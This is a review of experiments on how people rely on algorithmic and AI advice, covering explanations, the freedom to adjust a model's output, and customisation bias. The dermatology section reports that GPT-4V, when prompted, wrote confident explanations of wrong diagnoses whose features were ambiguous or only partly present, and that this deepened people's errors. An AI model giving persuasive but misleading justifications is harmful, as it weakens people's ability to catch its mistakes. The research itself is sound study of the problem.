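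A method called anchor LIME produced the rules. It searches for a few facts about a person that are enough to settle the model's prediction, almost regardless of the other facts. In an invented example, the model predicts reoffending for anyone under 25 with more than three earlier offences. Such a rule reads like one path through a decision tree, but it is an after-the-fact explanation and doesn't show how the model treats people the rule doesn't cover.

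People who saw the rules followed the predictions no more often than people who saw the predictions alone, and they weren't significantly more accurate. Both groups followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, and seeing the rules didn't detectably help people tell the two apart. In the reoffending task, 10 of the 50 people without rules were more accurate than the model, compared with 3 of the 50 with rules. Those numbers are too small to show that the rules did harm, but they provide no evidence that the rules helped people find the model's mistakes.

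People had little to gain from following the reoffending model, which was right about 69% of the time, compared with 64% for people working alone. The income model was right about 84% of the time. Its predictions made people more accurate, but again, adding the rules made no significant difference.

### Moles and written explanations

Language models can now write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation, and these explanations seem to affect people more than charts or rules do. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an image-recognition model. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong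 about two.

One group saw only the model's diagnosis and its confidence. The other groups got one of three explanations: a heat map of the regions that most affected the model's diagnosis, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The table shows how much the model's help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
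|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations had the largest effects, both helpful and harmful. They did more harm than the diagnosis alone when the model was wrong (p = 0.035), although the overall differences between the displays were not significant.

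All three kinds of explanation were produced after the fact, and the written ones were especially remote from the diagnostic model's own logic. GPT-4V, a separate language model that can process images, wrote them. The researchers gave it each photograph with the diagnostic model's answer and asked it to explain that answer, even when the answer was wrong.

One photograph showed a harmless but irregular mole that the model had classed as melanoma. The written explanation was that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Someone who checked this against the photograph would probably have agreed, and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that the features used in the explanations were rarely made up, but were often ambiguous or only partly present.

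Dermatologists rated the quality of each explanation. When the model was right, even low-quality text improved people's accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than low-quality heat maps or similar photographs did. The instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious text might be less persuasive.

Whether such explanations help overall depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with the bare diagnosis, written explanations added 4.8 points when the model was right and cost another 6.5 when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases the model gets right, the gain and the loss cancel out when

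4.8p = 6.5(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.58. The model in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so the explanations raised average accuracy even though they made its mistakes more harmful. With a model that was right half the time, they would have lowered it. This calculation assumes that people would react in the same way to a worse model, which they might not if they noticed its mistakes. It also treats all errors as equally bad, whereas missing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone to a doctor about a harmless mole.

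### Did the doctors resist?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, diagnosing skin diseases from photographs. The doctors could type up to three possible diagnoses. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and the model's advice raised this by 21.5 points. The increase was 25.8 points when the model gave only a diagnosis and 17.7 when it added a written explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27).

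Incorrect advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever display they saw. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the model against their training, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the results may exaggerate how well the doctors resisted. People who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A doctor who switches from their own wrong diagnosis to the model's wrong one has followed bad advice, but their accuracy doesn't fall.

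The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It counts people as deferential if they are never right when the model is wrong. A doctor who ignored the model and had the average unaided accuracy of 11.5% would have a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting two such cases wrong, so most doctors who ignored the model would be counted as deferential. More of the 320 medical students who also did the task met the definition, which may be because they deferred more or because they knew less.

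The written explanations did help doctors judge their own accuracy. The correlation between doctors' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without any AI. A doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, which may matter more in practice than a slightly more accurate diagnosis from a photograph.

### Choosing which ideas to reject

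Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested written explanations in a real selection process. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, had to decide which of 48 entries in a global health competition would advance. The researchers recruited 72 experts and 156 other screeners. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. The screeners made some decisions alone, some with only GPT-4's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale.

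GPT-4 wrote both the recommendation and the rationale, so the two were more closely connected than in the skin study. Even so, Lane and colleagues describe the rationale as a plausible story, not an account of how the model worked, so it counts as an after-the-fact explanation.

Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without its rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than screeners working alone. They followed GPT-4 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when they saw its rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which they could check against the facts in the application. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

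The extra adherence didn't improve decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the experiment, covers 3,002 decisions. It reports that both kinds of AI help led to better screening than no help, but that adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement.

The newest version is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Screeners who saw rationales were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject an entry, including entries that an expert panel thought should advance. The researchers say the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", where a person spots and rejects a bad recommendation. Wright doesn't say how many such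 overrides the rationales prevented, so it's hard to judge how serious this was.

According to a summary of the study by Okoone, a technology consultancy, screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, compared with 54% when they worked without seeing its advice. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway. If these figures are right, the rationales mostly changed which recommendations people followed, rather than how many. A manager who looked only at the agreement rate would see almost no difference between the two versions, even if one led staff to reject more good ideas.

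The right answers are also less certain here than in the skin study, where tests such as biopsies had established whether a mole was cancerous. Nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded. A rejection counts as wrong if the expert panel disagreed with it, and the panel could have been wrong too.

### Experts who did better with explanations

In other experiments, explanations helped people rely on recommendations more appropriately. Senoner and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested explanations with factory workers who inspect products and radiologists who read chest X-rays. According to Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, the explanations improved these experts' performance because they led them to follow accurate recommendations more often and made it easier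 to reject inaccurate ones.

The explanations were heat maps, produced after the fact, showing which parts of an image had influenced the model. The skin study used the same kind of explanation, and it made little difference to the public. An inspector who knows what a faulty component looks like can check the highlighted area to see whether the model has found a fault, but someone with no medical training can look at the highlighted edge of a mole and still not know whether it is dangerous.

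Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, found a similar benefit among eight professionals who analyse recordings of patients' sleep. They look for arousals, brief disturbances that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. Each participant analysed about twelve hours of recordings, sometimes alone and sometimes with a neural network that marked likely arousals.

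The black-box version of the network showed only its marks. The version the researchers call transparent also showed the network's confidence, the cutoff for marking an arousal, and the parts of the signal that contributed most. A separate method, DeepLift, calculated those contributions afterward, and the network itself remained opaque.

Some participants had the network's help from the start, while others scored a recording themselves and then used the network to check their work. Among those who used it as a check, the version with explanations improved median performance at finding individual arousals by about 30% over the black box, but it also took them longer.

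Eight people is a very small sample, even if they were suitable participants. The researchers also measured performance against the clinical standard used to train the network, so anyone who moved closer to the network's answers would tend to score better. Some of the 30% may therefore come from people following the network more, rather than judging better when to override it.

### What makes an explanation useful?

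These results may differ from the discouraging ones because the user can check the answer. A sleep professional can look at the signal and decide whether it contains an arousal, while a screener who reads that a project "lacks originality" has nothing comparable to look at.

The screening experiment supports this idea. The same screeners used the same model for objective and subjective criteria, but the rationales increased adherence only on the subjective ones. The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who looked more closely at a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when they saw a rationale. Screeners who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more, so the clicks don't prove that checking caused the overrides. Objective and subjective criteria also differ in other ways, and people may want more guidance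 when there is no definite answer.

People can't always tell whether an AI's answer is right by checking its reasons. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which people saw the keywords behind an AI's guesses about whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Some keywords were relevant, such as "research", and others were gendered, such as "she". The explanations didn't improve people's decisions. "She" is a poor reason to classify someone as a teacher, but the person may be a teacher anyway, so someone who overrides every guess based on a bad reason will override some correct ones.

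Expertise probably matters because it lets people check explanations, but the evidence is mixed. The public did worse than doctors when given wrong advice about skin, subject to the doubts above. But experts in the screening experiment were as susceptible as everyone else, perhaps because knowing a lot about global health doesn't help much with judging whether an idea is original. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, cited by Kraft and colleagues, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while the most experienced did not benefit significantly. Explanations may help most when people know enough to check them but not enough to find the answer on their own.

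The timing of the advice may matter too. In the sleep study, explanations worked best as a check on work people had already done. In the skin study, among doctors given written explanations, showing the model's diagnosis first increased the share classed as deferential by 19 points, the largest increase for any display. This is weak evidence, because the measure is flawed and final accuracy was about the same in either order, but it fits Xu's suggestion that people use explanations differently once they have formed their own opinion.

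A decision tree would do well on some of these points. The reasons it shows are the ones that produced its recommendation, and the user can check each step against the patient's record. In the pneumonia example, the doctor can confirm that the patient is 71 and lives alone, and would notice if a nurse had entered the wrong age. But she can't tell from the tree whether living alone is a good reason to admit this patient. People can also miss a model's errors even when they can see how it works, as in the three-bathroom apartment example.

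The tree is less likely to persuade people through good writing, because "Age 65 or older: yes" doesn't sound like a specialist who has thought carefully about the case. A hospital could lose that advantage by having a language model turn the tree's path into a reassuring paragraph. The language model might report the path accurately, but it could also add plausible medical reasons that the tree never used.

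### Wanting explanations and acting on them

People generally like explanations, including ones that don't change what they do. When Laxar and colleagues asked the Vienna doctors months later how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system that explained its advice and 4 to the other. Yet they had given the explained advice slightly less weight, if anything. The doctors could judge their own behaviour to some extent, since those who said the software had influenced them more had moved further towards its estimates. They seem to have trusted the system that explained its advice more without relying on it more.

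Diprose and colleagues found a similar gap in a 2020 survey about a hypothetical risk calculator. Physicians preferred outputs with after-the-fact explanations to unexplained ones, but the explanations didn't change what they said they would do for the patient. Since the survey asked about intentions, it can't show what the physicians would have done on a ward.

Chanda and colleagues found that dermatologists trusted a melanoma system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its recommendations than when a similar system did not (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*). Xu and colleagues cite this study as consistent with their own finding that explanations did not significantly change final accuracy. If a hospital asked its dermatologists, they would probably favor buying the system with explanations, but their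 preference would not be evidence that it improves diagnoses.

In the experiment with if-then rules, 34 of the 100 people who saw rules said they had used the AI at least partly, compared with 21 of the 100 who saw only predictions. But the two groups' decisions matched the AI's about equally often. Seeing a rule may have made people more aware of the advice, or given them something to mention when asked how they had decided.

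Sometimes people rely on a model more than they admit. Kraft and colleagues describe research in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but followed it anyway. In their own study, most participants preferred to have the network's help from the start, which was faster, although using it as a later check gave more accurate counts of arousals.

People may also avoid an explanation when they expect to dislike it. In Alex Chan's working paper *Preference for Explanations* (2025), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default risk to decide on real $10,000 loans. According to *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), Chan found that people avoid examining an algorithm's reasons when it would make them morally uncomfortable. A loan officer might prefer not to know, for example, that an applicant's neighbourhood had counted against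 her. If the bank used a points score and printed it on the application form, the officer could hardly avoid finding out.

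## Being allowed to adjust the model's output

Output control lets people change a model's prediction, whether or not they know how the model arrived at it. An explanation alone doesn't let them do this. The best-known evidence for output control comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who named algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they asked people to predict how American high-school students had done on a standardised maths test. Each prediction was a percentile, so 70 means that the student did better than about 70% of those who took the test.

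Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject and how many of their friends weren't going to college. They were told that a statistical model used the same nine facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but they didn't see how it worked. Before making 20 forecasts for a bonus, they chose once between using the model's forecasts and using their own. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust each one by a limited amount, or replace ten of the 20 with their own. Anyone who didn't choose the model made all 20 forecasts without seeing the model's.

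The table shows the share of people who chose the model. In the airline study, which appears in an earlier version of the paper, people had to rank American states by number of departing air passengers.

| Study | No changes allowed | Small change to every forecast | Any change to 10 of 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, university lab | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
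| Test scores, online | 47% | 71% (up to 10), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | – |

The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. The 71%, 71% and 68% in the last row don't differ significantly (p = 0.81), even though two percentiles is a very small adjustment to a model that is off by 17.5 on average. An adjustment that small was also worth almost nothing in money, because the bonus in that study fell by ten cents for every five percentiles of average error. Moving every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would cut an average error of 17.5 to 15.5 at best, which earned the same bonus.

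This counts against the idea that people prefer an adjustable model because they think they know something the model doesn't. People who think they have useful knowledge should care whether they can adjust a forecast by two percentiles or ten. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not a lot. People also didn't use all the control they had. On average, those allowed to move forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 5.0, those allowed 5 moved them by 2.6, and those allowed 2 moved them by 1.3.

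People may want control over forecasts whether or not an algorithm made them. In a supplementary study, people preferred using the forecasts of a previous participant, who was not an expert, when they could modify them.

A German experiment found a similar effect with share prices. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, offered students a forecasting program, and 44% of the 52 who couldn't influence it chose to use it. Among another 52, who could move its forecasts by up to €5, 69% did. (A third group could influence one of the program's inputs, which is a form of customisation.)

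In all these experiments, people chose before they had any experience with the model. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore ran a study with 818 participants and two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, half had to accept the model's forecasts and the rest could adjust them. Everyone then learned their average error and chose a method for the second round. Of those who could adjust the forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had to accept them.

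Being free to change the model's forecasts seems to have made people more willing to leave them unchanged. Another possible explanation is that the people who had to accept the forecasts made none of their own, so they had less chance to find out how hard the task was.

### Bike rentals with the model visible or hidden

Participants in those studies couldn't see how the model worked. If they could have, they might have felt less need to adjust its output, since people may want to intervene partly because they don't know what the model has overlooked, or they might have made better adjustments. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, the 2025 bike-rental experiment mentioned earlier.

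The 280 participants, recruited online, predicted how many bikes people had rented at a given time on a given day. They could earn up to £5 for accuracy. They knew that average demand was 190 bikes and that the model was typically off by 80. The model was additive:

predicted rentals = baseline + f₁(time of day) + f₂(type of day) + f₃(temperature) + f₄(humidity) + f₅(wind speed) + f₆(weather)

Each f is a separate effect that the reader looks up on its own plot. In an invented example, the baseline is 190 and the plots give +150 for the time of day, +10 for a working day, +60 for the temperature, −20 for humidity, −5 for wind and −70 for rain. The prediction is 315 bikes, and the reader can see that it would have been 385 without the rain effect. The plots can be curved, so predicted demand can rise with temperature and then level off.

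A careful reader could also notice that, because the effects are separate, the model adds the same amount for a given time of day on a Sunday as on a Monday, even though commuters mostly ride on working days. That would be a good reason to lower the forecast for early Sunday morning.

The researchers showed the plots to 141 people and hid them from the other 139. They also randomly varied how much people could change the predictions: not at all, by up to 50 bikes, or as much as they liked. People in the first two of these conditions had to choose between the model and their own forecasts before starting, while those in the third saw each prediction and used it however they wanted.

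Being able to adjust the model's output made people more likely to choose the model. Of the 88 people who could adjust it, 65 chose the model (73.9%), compared with 47 of the 92 who couldn't (51.1%), a significant difference (p = 0.003). Seeing the plots made little difference. The model was chosen by 62 of the 97 people who saw them (63.9%) and 50 of the 83 who didn't (60.2%, p = 0.72).

The next table gives the average error of people's final predictions, in bikes.

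| Permitted change | Model visible | Model hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bikes | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Any | 96.6 | 102.7 |

Errors were smaller when people could adjust the predictions (p < 0.001), but people allowed any change did not do significantly better than people allowed a change of up to 50 bikes. Errors were also a little smaller in every row when the model was visible, but the overall difference of about 7 bikes wasn't significant (p = 0.09).

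Bohlen and colleagues found no sign that the effect of seeing the model depended on how much people could change its predictions (p ≈ 0.8 for the interaction). If transparency could substitute for control, seeing the plots should help most when people have no control. The averages lean that way, with a gap of 15 bikes in the top row and 6 in the bottom row. But the difference between those gaps, about 9 bikes, has a standard error of about 13, so it could easily be noise, and the experiment can't rule out a fairly large interaction either. The test covers only errors, because the paper reports people's choices for each factor separately and not for each combination.

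Sixty-eight people did better than the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Of the 68 people who worked without the predictions, only one beat the model. Up to two-fifths of the 165 people who could both see and change the predictions improved on the model, but this is weak evidence that adjustment helps, because someone who nudged each prediction up or down at random by a few bikes would also beat the model nearly half the time. People who could change the predictions freely had an average error of about 100 bikes, compared with the model's usual 80.

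### How much the null result can rule out

The effect of transparency on choice was not significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero. The published counts are enough to calculate a 95% confidence interval:

difference = 62/97 − 50/83 = 0.639 − 0.602 = 0.037

standard error = √(0.639 × 0.361 / 97 + 0.602 × 0.398 / 83) = 0.0725

interval = 0.037 ± 1.96 × 0.0725 = −0.105 to 0.179

The data are therefore compatible with the plots putting off about 10 people in every 100 and with their winning over about 18. A hospital choosing between two decision aids would care a good deal about 18 extra doctors in every hundred. (Slightly more of the people with the visible model were in the condition without changes, which probably hides about one point of any benefit.)

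The same calculation for output control gives an interval from 9 to 37 points, so control almost certainly helped. Whether it helped more than transparency is a little less certain. The two estimates differ by about 19 points, with a rough interval from −1 to 39. Bohlen and colleagues advise designers that control works better than transparency alone. They are probably right, but the choices in this experiment don't quite establish it.

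They estimate that a study would need 1,289 people to have a 95% chance of detecting transparency's effect on errors in their main analysis, and about 2,000 in the follow-up comparison. By the same standard, a study would need roughly 9,000 people to detect a difference of 3.7 percentage points in how many choose the model, which might be too small to be worth detecting.

How participants saw the plots matters as much as the sample size. They saw them once, before they knew they would have to choose, and didn't see them again alongside each case, whereas the New York formula stayed on the screen with every apartment. To check a forecast, the bike-rental participants would have had to remember six plots, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone had studied them. The experiment therefore tests whether an introduction to a readable model makes people adopt it. It provides much less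 evidence about a doctor who can follow a decision tree's path for her patient.

People may still have learned from the plots how demand varies with the weather. Even those who turned the model down could then have made better forecasts on their own, which would lower their errors without increasing their use of the model.

### A hiring formula on display

A larger experiment also found little effect of transparency. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, recruited 744 people as workers and 754 as managers. Workers solved visual puzzles, counted zeros in grids of digits, and then did a "job task" that combined the two. Managers saw pairs of workers and tried to hire the one who had done better at the job task. They could then let an algorithm decide for them, and its choices would determine their bonus instead.

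For most participants, the algorithm used the two earlier scores and the worker's gender, and they knew this. (One group of workers had a version that ignored gender.) Some participants also saw the formula:

predicted job score = 0.33 × puzzle score + 0.39 × counting score − 0.35 if male + 2.6

A man who scored 5 on the puzzles and 6 on the counting has a predicted score of 1.65 + 2.34 − 0.35 + 2.6 = 6.24. A woman who scored 4 and 6 has a predicted score of 1.32 + 2.34 + 2.6 = 6.26, so the algorithm hires her despite her lower puzzle score. The 0.35-point deduction for men came from the data, in which women did better at the job task than men with the same earlier scores.

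Among managers who saw the algorithm's formula, 32.2% delegated to it, compared with 34.1% of those who didn't see it. The 95% interval for the difference, based on the published standard error, runs from about −10 to +6 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. The algorithm hired the better worker in 67% of pairs and the managers in 56%, so most managers would have gained by delegating. Seeing the formula barely changed the share who made the better choice for themselves, which was 36.3% with it and 34.9% without it. Among managers who learned how accurate their own hiring had been, the share was 52.6%.

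Workers chose whether a manager or the algorithm would decide between them and another worker. The algorithm was chosen by 46.7% of those who weren't shown its formula and 50.6% of those who were, and the interval for the difference is about −5 to +13 points. The workers were choosing who would judge them and had no recommendation to follow, so this result doesn't measure adherence. They did care about what information the algorithm used, as 59.1% of the group offered a gender-blind version chose it. Surprisingly, showing the formula affected men and women about equally, even though it clearly showed a deduction for men.

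Dargnies and colleagues offer two reasons why their result may not generalise. The formula was so simple that people may have thought it couldn't be any good, and some may not have understood it. Managers also had to delegate entirely or not at all, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have used a readable algorithm more if they could sometimes overrule it.

### More uptake, slightly worse predictions

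People who can adjust a model's output can make good predictions worse, a risk that transparency alone doesn't carry. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) measured this with the same maths-test task and a model from the earlier experiments. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between the model's predictions and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the prediction they received, while others could change it as much as they liked.

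When people could not adjust the predictions, they chose the model over a human adviser 66% of the time. Letting them adjust either adviser's predictions raised this by 7 percentage points (p = 0.01). The increases in the earlier experiments were much larger, at 20 to 40 points, but people there were choosing between the model and their own judgment. Because people here could adjust both advisers' predictions, the 7 points measure only how much more the option to adjust increased the model's appeal than the human adviser's.

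The average error was slightly higher with adjustments (18.0 percentiles) than without them (17.4 percentiles, p = 0.04). People changed 63% of the predictions, but they adjusted the more accurate ones more often (64%) than the least accurate quarter (60%), which were off by at least 26 percentiles. They also moved the more accurate predictions further, by 11.3 percentiles compared with 9.6.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a person will catch a model's worst mistakes. But the participants had no information that the model lacked. If a student has an unpromising profile but an excellent score, the model will predict too low a score, and most people would too. The result might have been different if participants had had extra information, as the doctor did about the visiting daughter.

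Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people adjust the model's output made them more accurate overall, while Sele and Chugunova found that it made them less accurate. The two results are compatible. In the Dietvorst study, people who refused the model had to rely on their own, much less accurate forecasts, so persuading them to use the model improved accuracy even if they then adjusted its output. In the Sele and Chugunova study, everyone received an equally good prediction whichever source they chose, so higher uptake could not improve accuracy, and the adjustments reduced it.

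In the Zurich experiment, unlimited adjustment made predictions 0.6 percentiles less accurate. In the two-round study, people who chose to work without the model were off by 24.5 percentiles, 6.5 more than the 18.0 in Zurich. On these rough figures, the accuracy gained when one person takes up the model because it is adjustable offsets the loss from about eleven people who would have used it anyway and now make its predictions slightly worse. The true ratio could be lower, because people who insist on working alone may be unusually poor forecasters. If an organisation already requires its staff to start from the model's prediction, allowing adjustment can't persuade any more of them to use it.

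### Is it adherence if you change the answer?

In these experiments, people choose once whether to use a model, before they have seen any of the forecasts they will be paid for. That choice shows whether they will adopt the model, whereas adherence is how closely they follow each recommendation afterwards. Someone who accepts a model they can't change will match all its forecasts, but only because they have given up the freedom to depart from them. If the model is adjustable, a person can adopt it and then change every forecast. They still count as a user, but their adherence depends on how far they move from the model's forecasts.

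Dietvorst and colleagues define use as a matter of degree: the more weight people give the model's forecast, the more they are using it. Their first study supplies enough figures to estimate the result. People who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 4.7 on average, while forecasts made without seeing the model's were 18.7 percentiles away from them. If everyone who refused the model ended up about that far away, the average distances are:

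no changes allowed: 0.32 × 0 + 0.68 × 18.7 = 12.7

changes of up to 10: 0.76 × 4.7 + 0.24 × 18.7 = 8.1

By this measure, being allowed to adjust the model's output increased adherence for the group as a whole. Adherence fell slightly for about 32 people in every 100, who would otherwise have accepted the model's forecasts unchanged but now move them by a few percentiles. It rose for another 44, who would otherwise have ignored the model but now stay fairly close to it.

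But another group in the same study saw the model's forecast for every student without having to choose the model, and could use the forecasts however they wanted. They ended up 8.2 percentiles away, almost exactly as close as the group with limited adjustments. Much of the gain may therefore come from getting people to look at the model's forecasts. In these experiments, people who refused the model also didn't see its forecasts, which is rarely the case at work. Participants in the house-price study saw the model's price whatever they thought of it.

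It is harder to let people adjust the output of a decision tree that gives a yes-or-no recommendation. A doctor can't adjust a recommendation to admit a patient by 10%, only override it, and doctors can usually do that already. The emergency doctors in the Canadian trial overrode at least 28% of the head rule's recommendations not to scan. The experiments don't suggest that giving doctors more freedom to override would help.

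A hospital could instead limit how often doctors override the tree, as in the conditions where people could replace ten of the 20 forecasts. In the airline study, people given this limit chose to use the model as often as people allowed to make small adjustments, but their final forecasts were no more accurate than those of the group that couldn't change the model's forecasts. They used their ten replacements to make large changes to forecasts that were mostly better than their own.

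Limiting the size of each change avoids that problem, but a tight limit rules out large changes, which are more likely to reflect something the model doesn't know. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced errors, while their small ones were unnecessary. Suppose a model's output is 82% in favor of admission, but the daughter's visit makes 30% the right figure. With a limit of ten points, the doctor could only lower it to 72%.

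## Configuring a model's logic: baseball and exercise experiments

Instead of output control, the hospital could offer customisation, for example by letting the doctor increase the weight the model gives to who is at home with the patient. This could improve the recommendations, because doctors know things about their patients that the model's builders didn't. But a doctor might also follow the model more just because she set it up, even when it is wrong.

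Solomon (2015), in *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, called this tendency customisation bias and tested it in two experiments. One used baseball predictions with settings that did nothing, and the other used exercise recommendations with settings that worked.

### Predicting baseball scores

Solomon recruited 249 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of 168. Most of the others had failed a short quiz on the rules of baseball. Participants predicted the scores of 12 real Major League games without knowing which teams had played. For each game, they went through the same steps:

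1. They saw a table of statistics comparing the two teams, such as winning percentage and home runs.
2. They saw which statistics the decision aid would emphasise when it simulated the game. One group chose these themselves, picking between one and five. The other group found them already chosen and couldn't change them.
3. They estimated how well the aid would do.
4. They saw the aid's recommended score.
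5. They entered their own prediction.

Participants earned 20 points for a perfect prediction. They lost 10 points for picking the wrong winner and one point for each run they were off on each team's score. A participant who predicted a 6–4 home win when the away team won 5–3 would earn 20 − 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 points. Their bonus, about $2.25 on average, depended on these points.

Customising the aid had no effect on its recommendations, which Solomon had fixed in advance. For eight games the aid recommended the true score, worth 20 points. For the other four it picked the wrong winner and recommended a score worth 5 points. The average was therefore (8 × 20 + 4 × 5) / 12 = 15 points, and participants knew this average.

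Participants didn't know that the buttons did nothing. They had read in the instructions that good settings would improve the aid and bad ones could harm it. On a seven-point scale, people who chose their settings rated their control over the aid's accuracy 2.3 points higher than people who didn't.

The sham settings kept the quality of the advice equal in both groups. If the settings had worked, people who configured the aid might have agreed with it more only because they had improved it.

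### Borrowed settings

The aid had to appear to emphasise something even for people who couldn't configure it. In an earlier baseball experiment published in 2014, Solomon gave the people in this group settings fixed in advance. They followed the aid less than people who chose their own settings did, but the result had two possible explanations.

Suppose Ana and Ben both think that pitching decides games. Ana sets her aid to emphasise pitching, while Ben's is preset to emphasise stolen bases. If Ana follows her aid more than Ben follows his, it may be because she chose the settings. It may also be because Ben thinks his aid emphasises the wrong thing, which would be a good reason to ignore it.

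The 2015 experiment dealt with this by matching people. Everyone first rated how useful each of 27 statistics would be for predicting games. The people who could configure the aid took part first, and Solomon kept their settings. Each later participant used the settings of the earlier participant whose ratings were most like their own. In the example, Ben gets Ana's pitching settings for every game. He should approve of them about as much as she does, but he didn't choose them, so any remaining difference between the two should come from the act of choosing.

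Solomon measured how alike two people's ratings were by cosine similarity, which treats each set of ratings as an arrow and equals 1 when both arrows point the same way. The average was 0.983, but high values are easy to get because arrows made of ratings from 1 to 5 all point in roughly the same direction. For example, someone who rates everything 4 and someone who alternates between 3 and 5 have a similarity of about 0.97. A better check is how much people liked their settings. Those who chose their settings rated them only 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale, and the main analysis adjusts for this difference.

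Solomon had to run one group after the other, so participants weren't randomly assigned to configure the aid or borrow someone else's settings. People who sign up early for an online study may differ from people who sign up later. Solomon found no meaningful differences in the characteristics measured beforehand, but the groups could have differed in other ways. They were also uneven in size, with 49 people who chose settings and 119 who borrowed them, including 12 who received the same person's settings.

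### More agreement but no more points

| Outcome | Difference for people who chose their settings |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the recommended winner | +7.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 12.9) |
| Closeness to the recommended score, out of 20 | +1.1 points (0.1 to 2.0) |
| Expected performance of the aid, on a seven-point scale | +0.04 points (−0.14 to 0.22) |
| Points earned | No significant difference (p = 0.517) |

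Participants agreed with the recommended winner 77% of the time overall, so the effect in the first row corresponds to agreement rates of roughly 82% versus 75%. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be anything from trivial to fairly large.

Some of the extra agreement was with bad advice. When people who had chosen their settings made a mistake, they were more likely than the others to have followed a poor recommendation and less likely to have rejected a good one. Solomon gives both differences as 9%, apparently as shares of each group's mistakes. The test seems to treat each person's 12 decisions as independent, so this result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.05) suggests.

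The extra agreement didn't affect the points, which isn't surprising because participants averaged 14.9 points per game and would have earned 15 by copying every recommendation. Moving closer to the aid's advice therefore gained them about as many points on the eight good recommendations as it lost them on the four poor ones. The same tendency would probably have raised scores with a more reliable aid and lowered them with a less reliable one.

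### Why choosing settings might matter

People who chose their settings expected almost exactly the same performance from the aid as people who borrowed theirs, so higher expectations probably don't explain the effect. Solomon had expected people to think an aid would work better once they had set it up, partly because of Ellen Langer's research on the "illusion of control", in which people bet more on a card if they had drawn it from the deck themselves.

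This wasn't because expectations are hard to shift or make no difference. In a separate baseball experiment with 62 people, Solomon told half of them that the aid averaged 18 points and the other half that it averaged 12, and also varied how good its data and settings looked. This changed expected performance by about 1.25 points on the same scale, and each point raised agreement with the recommended winner by about 9 percentage points. At that rate, even the top of the interval in the table, 0.22 points, would explain only 2 of the 7 points of extra agreement. (Solomon calls the effect of expectations a bias too, but it is reasonable to follow an aid more after hearing that it scores 18 instead of 12.)

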